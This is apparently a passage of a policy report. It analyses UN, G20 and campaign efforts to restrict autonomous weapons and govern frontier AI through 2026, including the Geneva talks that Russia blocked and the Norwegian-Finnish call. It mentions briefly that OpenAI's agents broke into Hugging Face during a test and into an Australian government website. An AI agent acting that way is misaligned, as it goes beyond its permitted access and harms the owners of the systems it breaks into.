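|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 to 5 | 152 to 4 | For |
| 2024 | 161 to 3 | 166 to 3 | For |
| 2025 | 156 to 5 | 164 to 6 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 to 5 | – | Against |

These majorities are large, but they have not grown, and a government could vote for either resolution without promising to give up a weapon. The 2024 resolution arranged talks in New York that were open to all states, including those outside the Geneva convention, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The 2025 resolution asked the Geneva experts to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

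The abstentions are more revealing. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) names China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine among the 15 states that abstained in December 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also abstained, a few months before they decided to leave the landmine treaty. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the opponents in October 2026 as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

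In September 2026 the Geneva experts finally agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. But American and Russian delegates first spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which draws on reporting by the Guardian.

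### What happened in Geneva in November 2026

The convention's members were to decide the next step at a review conference from 16 to 20 November. Fifty states led by Ireland had asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The group included France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico but not Britain, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The Red Cross counted more than 70 states in favour of starting negotiations.

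On the Monday, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, so the delegates had to continue informally and in private. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* also reports that the American government wanted to spread any negotiations over five years.

The argument then centred on a few words. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the successive drafts. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his account of the wording is detailed and the outcome he describes matches the news agencies' reports.

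Most delegations supported the original proposal to "negotiate" a binding "protocol" by 2028. By Thursday evening both words were in brackets. On Friday afternoon someone suggested a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand. During the night the majority gave up on the protocol and offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning it offered to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without deciding whether it would be binding. Russia still refused. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

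The expert group now has two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Campaigners were harsher, and one told the Associated Press that governments had merely put off the problem for two more years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports.

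Løvold blames the United States along with Russia. But diplomats who spoke to the Guardian said Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. The Americans did not want a binding treaty either. They mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of these weapons that week, but would not turn the idea into law.

Other governments may have been privately relieved. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* and RBC-Ukraine, both relying on the Guardian, list South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany as opponents of a binding law. But France and Germany had supported the Irish proposal a month earlier. France reportedly wanted a mixture of binding and voluntary measures, which may explain why it appears on both sides. Germany's position is less clear. Under a consensus rule, such governments can support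 a treaty in public and rely on Russia to block it, but a vote would force them to take a side.

China was among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol, or at least a willingness to accept one. If China was sincere, a treaty negotiated elsewhere might include at least one great power. But China has not had to prove its sincerity, because Russia was sure to object.

### Why the landmine strategy may not work here

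Many campaigners now want to negotiate outside the convention, as Canada did for landmines. In *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, Horowitz and Macdonald (2017) gave three reasons why the landmine campaign would be difficult to copy. Nine years later, each reason looks somewhat different.

They began with the definition. Everyone knew what a landmine was, so governments could agree to ban it and settle the details afterwards. It was much less clear whether the term "autonomous weapon" covered, for example, a missile that homes in on its target after launch. The definition agreed in September helps with this, but an inspector still could not tell by looking at a particular drone whether it was autonomous. Autonomy depends on software, and an army may fly the same aircraft by remote control one day and let it choose targets the next.

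In 2017 these weapons also had no known victims. This has probably changed, since activists say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in some conflicts. But the victims are hard to identify, because an autonomous drone leaves the same wounds as a piloted one, and only the army that sent it knows whether a person or the drone chose the target. Hospital records therefore cannot help this campaign the way they helped the one against landmines.

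The most important difference between landmines then and autonomous weapons now is military value. Autonomous weapons can react faster than people and keep working when an enemy jams their radio link. The richest armies were losing interest in landmines when the campaign against them began, but nearly all of those armies are now turning to autonomous drones. A government that gives up these drones has to worry about a neighbour that keeps them.

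Some political scientists who favour regulation have therefore advised the campaign to change its approach. They worried that better software might one day disprove its claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. They thought it safer to argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also recommended a duty to keep weapons under human control, instead of a ban on a category that nobody could define. They advised against leaving the convention. In 2020 only 30 states supported a ban, and no government had taken the lead as Canada had on mines and Norway on cluster munitions.

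The campaign has moved some way towards this advice and now wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. This would ban a drone that hunts individuals without also banning missile defences. As Horowitz and Macdonald warned, "meaningfully" still has to be defined, and armies will disagree about whether a soldier who has two seconds to approve a target is in control.

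Campaigners have taken the opposite position on the choice of forum. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the American five-year plan and said that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. The landmine treaty took about that long to negotiate. Campaigners can also point out that support is much wider than in 2020, and that governments banned blinding lasers before armies relied on them. They see the military value of autonomous weapons as a reason to hurry, because the weapons will become harder to give up.

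These are good arguments for starting soon, but they do not make the most heavily armed countries likely to join. If Russia, the United States, Israel and most makers of armed drones stayed away, the other governments could finish a treaty quickly, but it would cover few of the weapons.

### Ways out of the deadlock

Members could also try to end the consensus rule without leaving. The convention does not clearly require consensus, which is mainly a tradition in Geneva, and some of the same political scientists suggested pressing for a majority vote. A protocol adopted that way would bind Russia only if Russia accepted it, so the legal result would be much like that of a separate treaty, but the great powers would still be present while the others negotiated. They might also retaliate by abandoning talks on other weapons, and several of the members who would have to vote for the change seem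 comfortable with the present rule.

Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty took a different course. They negotiated by consensus until they had a complete text, then took it to the General Assembly when only a few governments were blocking it. No complete text exists on autonomous weapons, so even a government that expects Russia to block the result has a reason to use the next two years in Geneva to negotiate one. The danger is that the drafters will keep making concessions to Russia and the United States, as they did in November, and then take a weak text to the General Assembly without either country's support.

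| Route | What made it work | Position on autonomous weapons in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree by consensus (blinding lasers) | Few armies relied on the weapon, and a narrow rule spared the uses they valued | Many armies are building them, and Russia refused even to "negotiate" |
| Draft by consensus, then vote elsewhere (Arms Trade Treaty) | A finished text, with only three isolated governments against it | No finished text, and the United States is among the opponents |
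| Negotiate elsewhere (landmines, cluster munitions) | A determined host, a recognisable weapon, and several owners willing to give it up | Austria and Ireland might host, but the drone makers have not committed themselves |

None of the three fits well, but a government that wants a treaty could prepare for more than one by working on a draft in Geneva while it finds out which countries would come to a conference elsewhere. It should decide in advance which concessions would make the Geneva text worthless, such as removing any requirement for human control, because almost any agreement looks better than none to tired negotiators late at night.

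We should have a better idea of who was right after the result in 2028. Those who want to stay would have a strong case if Russia and the United States accepted a binding protocol that made them change a weapon or how they use it. A protocol that only restated the existing laws of war would not be enough, even if every great power signed it, because those laws already apply to autonomous weapons.

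Another failure in the talks will show that this forum cannot produce a treaty, but not that another one can. The case for leaving depends on who joins a separate treaty. Signatures from 120 countries that own no autonomous weapons would prove little. It would mean much more if Türkiye, South Korea, France or Ukraine joined and then cancelled a weapon, refused an export or put a person back in charge of choosing targets.

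## What the Security Council, the G20 and the General Assembly let smaller states do

Russia could hold up the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons because every decision there needed its consent. A single objector has less power in some other forums. No single country can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly, and the Security Council veto does not apply to every vote. The G20, a group of large economies, works by consensus, but its members take turns as chair, and the chair largely decides what the group discusses. Smaller states have used all three forums to confront the United States and China with the risks of frontier AI. By late November 2026 they had obtained high-level meetings, a scientific panel and a series of pledges, but no binding rules for developers.

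### Votes that no permanent member can veto

The Security Council has five permanent members and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Any decision needs at least nine of the fifteen votes. A permanent member can veto a substantive decision, such as imposing sanctions, by voting against it, but abstaining does not block it. No permanent member can veto procedural decisions, which include adding a subject to the agenda, inviting an outsider to speak, and calling the General Assembly into emergency session.

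| How the fifteen vote | Procedural decision | Substantive resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ten elected members for, five permanent members against | Passes | Fails |
| Nine for, one permanent member against, five abstaining | Passes | Fails |
| Nine for, six abstaining | Passes | Passes |
| Five permanent and three elected members for, seven elected members abstaining | Fails | Fails |

The Security Council's ten elected members could put AI on the agenda even if every permanent member objected. The permanent members need at least four elected members' votes to pass anything, so any seven elected members can block a resolution by not voting for it.

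Permanent members do lose procedural votes. In December 2014 the Council voted 11 to two to take up human rights in North Korea, with China and Russia against. In February 2022 it called an emergency session of the General Assembly on Ukraine over Russia's objection. A permanent member could in theory insist that a question is substantive and then veto it, but none has succeeded in doing this for decades.

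To pass a substantive resolution, the elected members have to write a text that no permanent member will vote against. In March 2024 all ten jointly proposed a resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza. The United States had vetoed earlier texts but abstained on this one. The resolution passed with 14 votes, but the fighting continued.

The Security Council's presidency rotates monthly in English alphabetical order, so an elected member presides once or twice during its term. The president chairs the meetings, proposes the month's programme and usually picks the theme of at least one large debate. Members can also hold "Arria-formula" meetings, named after the Venezuelan ambassador Diego Arria, who in 1992 invited his colleagues to hear a priest from Bosnia. The host needs no vote and can invite anyone, but the meetings are unofficial and produce no decisions.

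### Resolution 1325

Elected members and campaign groups combined these tools in 2000. Amnesty International, International Alert, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and others wanted the Council to treat women's experience of war and their part in ending wars as security issues. Bangladesh, which held the Council presidency in March, issued a statement on the subject for International Women's Day. In May, Namibia hosted a UN seminar on women in peacekeeping. Meanwhile, the campaign groups formed a working group, gave delegations research and suggested wording.

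Namibia held the Council presidency in October and scheduled an open debate. The day before the debate, women from countries including Sierra Leone and Somalia spoke to Council members at an Arria-formula meeting. On 31 October the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1325, which called for more women in peace negotiations and better protection from sexual violence.

More than 100 governments have since written national plans to carry out the resolution, but women are still a small minority in most peace talks, and there is no penalty for leaving them out. The elected members and their allies did impressive work in winning unanimous support for a marginal idea in less than a year, but no permanent member had to give up a weapon or an industry to vote for it. Restraining frontier AI would require two of the permanent members to give up far more.

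### The Council hears from the AI companies

The Council has held at least four high-level meetings on AI.

| Date | President | Main outside speakers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Britain | Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University |
| September 2025 | South Korea | The Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford University |
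| September 2026 | France | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face |

South Korea was the only elected member among the four. Elected members have also used informal meetings. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one on AI and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece organised another on AI and security with France and South Korea in April 2025.

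At the first high-level meeting, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned governments not to use it to censor people, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) reports that France convened the September 2026 meeting during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. OpenAI's Altman briefed the Council alongside a co-founder of Hugging Face, an AI software platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into during a test that July. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported beforehand that Amodei and Delangue would speak remotely.

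Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei's requests, listed in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), included agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better means of verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. Executives may ask to be regulated because they are frightened, or because they want rules that would also hold back their competitors.

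The great powers did not change their positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that nobody could effectively regulate a technology they did not yet fully understand. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and cooperate mainly by sharing good practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency procedures. China risked little by doing so, because American opposition made it unlikely that China would soon be held to a binding rule.

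The Security Council has apparently not passed a resolution on AI after any of the four meetings, and the American and Chinese governments had planned their own AI talks well before the latest meeting.

The Security Council can create duties for every country when its permanent members agree. In 2004, resolution 1540 obliged all states to pass and enforce laws against non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A resolution on AI and biological weapons could build on it, because no permanent member wants terrorists to have such weapons. An elected member could draft the resolution and find out whether any other member would vote against it. If it passed, governments would have to police the misuse of AI, but they would not have to regulate the pace of AI development.

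### What a G20 presidency can do

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no charter or permanent staff, and its communiqués are not legally binding. The leaders' representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate them by consensus. A member can reject a sentence it disagrees with, and if the others will not drop it, the chair may have to publish a summary in its own name instead.

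The G20 presidency changes every year. The country that holds it picks the priorities, runs the meetings, circulates the drafts and invites guests. It can also ask bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to prepare reports. When a middle power holds the presidency, the United States and China have to respond to its proposals for a year, though they can still refuse them.

Japan used its 2019 G20 presidency to get the group's first text on AI. That June, ministers endorsed principles drawn from those the OECD had adopted the month before. Under the principles, AI should benefit people, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, work safely, and have someone accountable for it. China, Russia and India do not belong to the OECD, but through the G20 they endorsed principles they had not written.

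The G20's AI principles were voluntary and too general to settle a dispute about a particular model. An AI company could say that it valued safety and still release any model it chose. Some of the OECD's work did become law. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in much the same words as the OECD does, but European lawmakers could have borrowed that definition without the G20.

A great power can use the G20 presidency too. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and took over the presidency a few days later. It cut back the working groups, chose deregulation, energy supplies and new technology as its themes, and announced that it would not invite South Africa to its meetings. South Africa, which had set up a task force on AI the year before, could do little about losing its seat because the G20 has no written rules on membership. The leaders' summit was due in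 Miami in December 2026. Governments that wanted safety rules for AI could expect little help from a presidency that had promised less regulation.

They are looking instead to Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency for 2027. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of its presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised at the General Assembly that Britain would lead work on a global AI agreement, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that Burnham has offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute, and wants to develop international standards and promote AI for problems such as cancer and dementia.

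Burnham will need American consent for whatever the G20 adopts. He would probably do best to start with a proposal close to what Kratsios says he accepts, such as a common form for reporting serious AI incidents. The British government is considering a law requiring such reports at home, and passing it first would strengthen its case abroad. South Korea is due to take over the G20 presidency from Britain in 2028, so two middle powers in a row could work on the same proposal.

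### A majority in the General Assembly

Most General Assembly resolutions need a simple majority, but important questions need two-thirds. Resolutions rarely bind governments, but the Assembly controls the UN's budget and can set up new bodies, so a majority can create an institution that a great power dislikes.

Smaller states can also use the General Assembly to start work that great powers later finish. From 1958, Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the Assembly to support an agreement to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, and in 1961 it unanimously backed the idea. The United States and the Soviet Union later drafted most of the treaty, and in 1968 Aiken was the first to sign it. The superpowers pursued it mainly because they had a strong interest in a treaty that let them keep their own weapons, but Ireland had raised the subject when they had other priorities.

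On AI, the great powers at first worked with the majority. The United States led a resolution on safe AI in March 2024, and China led one in July on helping poorer countries develop their own AI capacity. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. That September it adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which member states promised to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. An advisory group appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended both. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on how the panel and dialogue would work, and the Assembly approved the terms without a vote in August 2025.

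The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They summarise research for governments without recommending policies, and their mandate excludes military uses. That exclusion made the panel easier to agree on, but it leaves out uses of AI that many governments fear most.

The General Assembly's consensus ended when it had to appoint the panel's 40 members. In February 2026, 117 states, including China and Russia, voted for the appointments. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN. The panel still went ahead, with Bengio as one of its two chairs.

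According to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*, Guterres said the panel's first report shows that safeguards are trailing behind what AI can do. On 21 September the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported. In November the panel published a brief on helping countries build their own expertise, which recommends that they test AI systems in their own languages. AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a model that passes a test in English may fail one in another language.

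Guterres has asked AI developers and government safety institutes to cooperate with the panel, but the panel cannot demand a company's records. The UN's climate panel is a fair comparison. It published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention two years later, yet worldwide emissions kept rising for decades. An agreed account of a danger can help diplomats start negotiating, but it does not reduce the cost of addressing the danger.

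The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This can hardly be literally true, since the whole Assembly had already adopted resolutions on AI. But many poorer countries had been absent when the OECD and similar groups wrote their principles, and the Dialogue let them take part, although, like the panel, it cannot impose anything.

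Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, up from three in 2017. Most of that increase would probably have happened without any UN forum, because AI changed so much in those nine years.

### The Norwegian-Finnish call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had organised the ban on cluster munitions as foreign minister. In September 2026 he started phoning other leaders about AI, after a safety researcher at Anthropic publicly warned about how fast the technology was developing. He told a Norwegian news agency that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). He and Finland's president,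 Alexander Stubb, drafted a statement and released it on 21 September, while leaders were gathering in New York.

The signatories said that AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control, and that this should not widen the gap between countries in access to its benefits. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out three demands:

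1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
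3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The demand for "mandatory" testing is the strongest of the three, but it is addressed to companies, which cannot make testing a legal requirement. No signatory promised to make it compulsory in its own country. Testing before deployment would also do little about incidents that happen during the tests, as several did that summer. The international institution could be more ambitious, since it might check what developers do, but governments agreed only to "explore" it. Somebody would also have to tell it when a model had crossed a threshold, and at present the developer is usually the first to know.

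Press reports gave the number of signatory countries as 20, 21 or 22. Finnish President Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

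The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* says nine more countries joined soon afterwards. By 28 October more than 30 states and the Commission had joined, according to Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate*. The two accounts do not quite match, but support had grown by about half in five weeks.

The United States and China did not sign, and Trump's opposition to global rules made American support unlikely. Britain, France, Italy and Poland were also missing at the launch, according to the Greek outlet Infocom. Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil were missing too. A Chatham House article called Britain's absence noticeable. The Netherlands was the only signatory at the launch with a major chokepoint in the supply of AI chips, so the group's economic pressure would be limited.

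### Why the leaders did not ask for a pause

Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had called for slower AI development a few days before the launch. The governments deliberately asked for less than these executives, who were among those they wanted to restrain. Infocom, relying partly on an interview Stubb gave to Politico, reports that the organisers wanted to manage the risks without discouraging technological progress.

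Stubb said he and Støre did not take a doomsday view. He worried most about AI that helps people build biological weapons, agents that carry out cyberattacks, and autonomous systems that kill. A government can act on each of these without believing that AI will soon escape human control. He also hoped the United States and China would eventually join, and thought some safeguards would serve both countries' interests. A demand to stop would have made either country harder to persuade.

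It would also have lost some of the first signatories. The Emirates and Kazakhstan want more AI, and Kenya has little reason to support a pause that leaves it permanently behind. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore signed because it wanted to use AI well and therefore had to guard against its risks. Stubb personally favours a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, but he also left the form open to keep support broad, because some governments distrust the UN.

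Critics in Norway thought the call was too weak. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) quotes Morten Goodwin, a professor, as saying it had no real power. Goodwin is right about the text, and Støre has given up much of what made his earlier campaign against cluster munitions strong. The cluster munitions ban imposed a clear duty on its members, but Norway and its partners on AI have no frontier models to give up. Støre has chosen a weaker statement in the hope of bringing in the countries that have them.

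### From New York to Bridgetown

Støre and Stubb held a follow-up meeting by video on 28 October. Leaders from 31 countries took part, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. Moldova was under a large cyberattack that day. Its government thought AI had probably made the attack easier, and President Maia Sandu asked for access to defensive tools and expertise.

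Wong proposed starting with incident reports. He wanted AI developers and governments to share incidents even when nobody had been harmed, as airlines share near misses so that others can avoid the same accident. Interested countries could run a pilot before agreeing on anything larger. Australia's recent experience shows why sharing reports might help. One of OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government website, and the news site 444 reports that the company informed the government months later, in a message to a general email address.

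The meeting ended without a treaty plan. Experts from interested countries are to study how to make AI safer and what international mechanisms might help. The leaders also discussed principles that all states could accept and developers could apply.

France launched the Paris Call on 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the first countries, along with ten companies, while Libnanews counts seven. All of these countries except France had signed the Norwegian-Finnish call. The Paris Call went further in one respect, because developers themselves agreed to some independent testing and early warnings, and a public directory would list non-sensitive results. But Google and Meta did not sign, and the French announcement gave no timetable. Two weeks later President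 Macron said 18 heads of state and government had joined, and argued that companies should have to accept the principles before selling in a market.

Barbados and the UN hosted the next meeting, a summit in Bridgetown, on 23 November. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, they looked for principles and methods that countries could adapt to their own laws, and did not try to negotiate a treaty or binding rules.

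Much of the discussion was about who could respond to an AI emergency. A UN official said rich countries had about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries had six. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-backed network for building expertise has 27 centres in five regions, and that Guterres has proposed a global fund for the same purpose. The summit's statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, called for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua reported that participants also wanted stronger institutions there to manage AI risks.

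Prime Minister Mia Mottley was more combative. Asked whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, she said yes. She also thought her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and that this power should be a condition of buying the model. Barbados is too small a customer to insist on this alone, but the countries that joined the Norwegian-Finnish call could all write the same condition into their public contracts.

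At the end, Guterres asked governments to work on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. In the UN's account, he asked them to "begin discussions", but Agence France-Presse, cited by Mediafax, quotes him asking them to develop the framework within a year. Governments could agree to begin discussions much more easily than they could agree on a text by the end of 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 and says he will recommend the subject to his successor.

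### From attention to binding duties

All this activity makes it easy to mistake a busy calendar for progress. The results differ in how much they require of a developer.

| Kind of result | Examples on AI | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Security Council briefings, speeches at the General Assembly | Attend, agree and carry on |
| Shared evidence | The UN panel's reports; incident reports, if the pilot goes ahead | Keep its own data secret |
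| Commitments | The G20 principles of 2019, the Paris Call | Break its promise without a legal penalty |
| Binding duties | None so far from these three forums | – |

Governments do not always take these steps in order. The European Union imposed duties on developers before the UN panel existed, and countries can sign principles for decades without passing a law. Attention may still be useful, because a foreign minister who has to speak on AI in the Security Council needs someone at home to work out a position, and small ministries may have had nobody doing that before. But critics already concede that many governments are worried, and another summit with more signatures would add little to that.

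The incident-reporting pilot could provide better evidence by the end of 2027. It would matter if an American or Chinese developer reported a serious failure that was not already public, and another government used the report to prevent a similar one. Reports that only repeated what companies had already published would matter less. The UN panel would have shown some influence if a regulator cited its findings when refusing or delaying a model.

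Each signatory could also write the demand for mandatory testing into national law without approval from Washington or Beijing. If most of the 30 or so did, developers would face the same legal requirement across a large group of markets. It would be hard to blame the great powers if no signatory had passed such a law after a year.

The British presidency offers the clearest test of whether these forums can influence a great power. Smaller states could reasonably claim some credit if the United States agreed to independent testing or to sharing incident reports, after refusing both in 2026, and the drafts showed that the wording came from Norway, Singapore or Britain. They would still have to show that the two governments had not reached the same conclusion in their own talks. A communiqué that only repeated the 2019 principles would not be evidence of influence.

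## Whether advocates can move companies directly

Campaigners who cannot get a treaty can go to the manufacturers instead. A company does not need a vote in parliament to change what it does, and its customers, staff or shareholders may dislike how it makes money. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions both tried this in the United States, whose government has joined neither ban. Some companies did stop, though most gave up very little by doing so.

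### The companies that made parts for landmines

No American company made an anti-personnel mine from start to finish. The Pentagon hired a large contractor, which bought parts from many other firms, and workers often assembled the mines in government-owned plants. Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) identified 47 companies in this chain, more than twice as many as the Pentagon had acknowledged. Many of the names came from invoices that a lawsuit had made public.

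Human Rights Watch wrote to all 47 companies and asked them to promise never to supply mines again. It warned them that the campaign would publish their names and call on shareholders to act. Seventeen companies agreed, 17 refused and 13 did not reply in writing.

Motorola was the first company to promise, in the summer of 1996, and it wrote a 40-page guideline to make sure its staff complied. Several firms had apparently not known where their parts went, since a resistor or diode for a mine can be the same as one for a refrigerator. Some companies changed their policy soon after the researchers told them about the harm.

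The companies that refused included General Electric, Alliant Techsystems, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Thiokol. Alliant had won $336 million in contracts for anti-personnel and anti-tank mines over about ten years, and said its self-destructing mines were not to blame for the crisis. Raytheon had already sold the business that supplied mine parts, but said it did not generally renounce lines of work. AAI wrote that it had no intention of making mines in future, but asked to be left off the list of companies that had promised not to.

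An Italian manufacturer said that General Electric had supplied materials for 1.6 million anti-personnel mines between 1979 and 1993. General Electric answered that it knew of no current contracts, and it would not discuss past sales or make any promise about future ones. Although it sold household appliances to the public and so should have been the easiest of the companies to embarrass, Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines* records that it still had made no promise in 2000. By then 19 other companies had made one, and when Human Rights Watch wrote again to 27 of those that hadn't, only one changed its position.

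The companies gave up little by making these pledges. Mines do not seem to have brought any of these companies a significant part of its income, and American production had ended in 1996 because the Pentagon's stocks were full, so the pledges did not stop any current production. The Pentagon also still had suppliers. Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Moves Toward Making New Landmines* (2005) reported that the Pentagon was preparing to start production again, and Alliant helped to develop one of the new systems.

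### Why Textron stopped making cluster bombs

Textron was the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans its CBU-105 bomb, which scatters explosives that search for vehicles. After governments adopted the convention, the Dutch peace group PAX led the Stop Explosive Investments campaign, which asked banks and pension funds to drop companies that made the weapons. Wareham (2016), in *Statement during the Open Society Foundations' Event*, recalls that a manufacturer in Singapore stopped making them in November 2015, although its government had not banned them.

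Selling a company's shares does not take money from it, because another investor buys them. Divestment hurts a company when so many investors refuse to invest that it has to pay more to borrow or raise capital, or when its executives tire of being asked about one small product. Textron was not short of investors, since PAX counted nearly $12.5 billion that financial institutions had invested in it.

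The pressure grew after a Saudi-led coalition used the CBU-105 in Yemen in 2015. American rules allowed exports only if fewer than 1% of the explosives failed and the buyer kept them away from civilians. Researchers found several that had failed, and they also found evidence that the coalition had used the weapon in civilian areas. A reporter in Providence, Rhode Island, where Textron has its headquarters, started asking the company about the weapon, and three protesters chained themselves to its front doors. In May 2016 the White House suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia. In June the House of Representatives came within 12 votes of cutting off funds for authorising such transfers.

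On 30 August Textron announced that it would end production. In its filing with the financial regulator, it blamed "reduced orders" and the difficulty of getting sales approved in the "current political environment" (Abramson and Jensen, *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*, 2016). The company did not concede that the bomb was wrong, and a spokesman called it smart and reliable (ARY News, *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production*, 2016).

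Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* suggests that pressure from the financial sector probably contributed to the company's decision. It may have, but the campaign was judging its own work, and the loss of customers is a simpler explanation. The US military had budgeted no money for new CBU-105 cluster bombs since 2007, so Textron depended on foreign buyers, and each foreign sale needed US government approval.

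Campaigners can still claim some credit, because their research in Yemen helped make that approval hard to get. They seem to have influenced Textron mainly through the White House and Congress. They did this without the United States joining the treaty, but they needed a government that controlled the company's sales.

### Companies that reversed a decision

Employees have occasionally forced a company to give up something it wanted. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google's managers first defended the work, then decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped the ban from its principles.

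Microsoft also changed course under pressure. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and in September the company cut off some of the unit's services. Employees had been protesting for months, but Microsoft credited the journalists' reporting. CIVICUS's *AI and Civil Society* says tech workers' campaigns on this subject educated the public, a more modest claim than that they changed the company.

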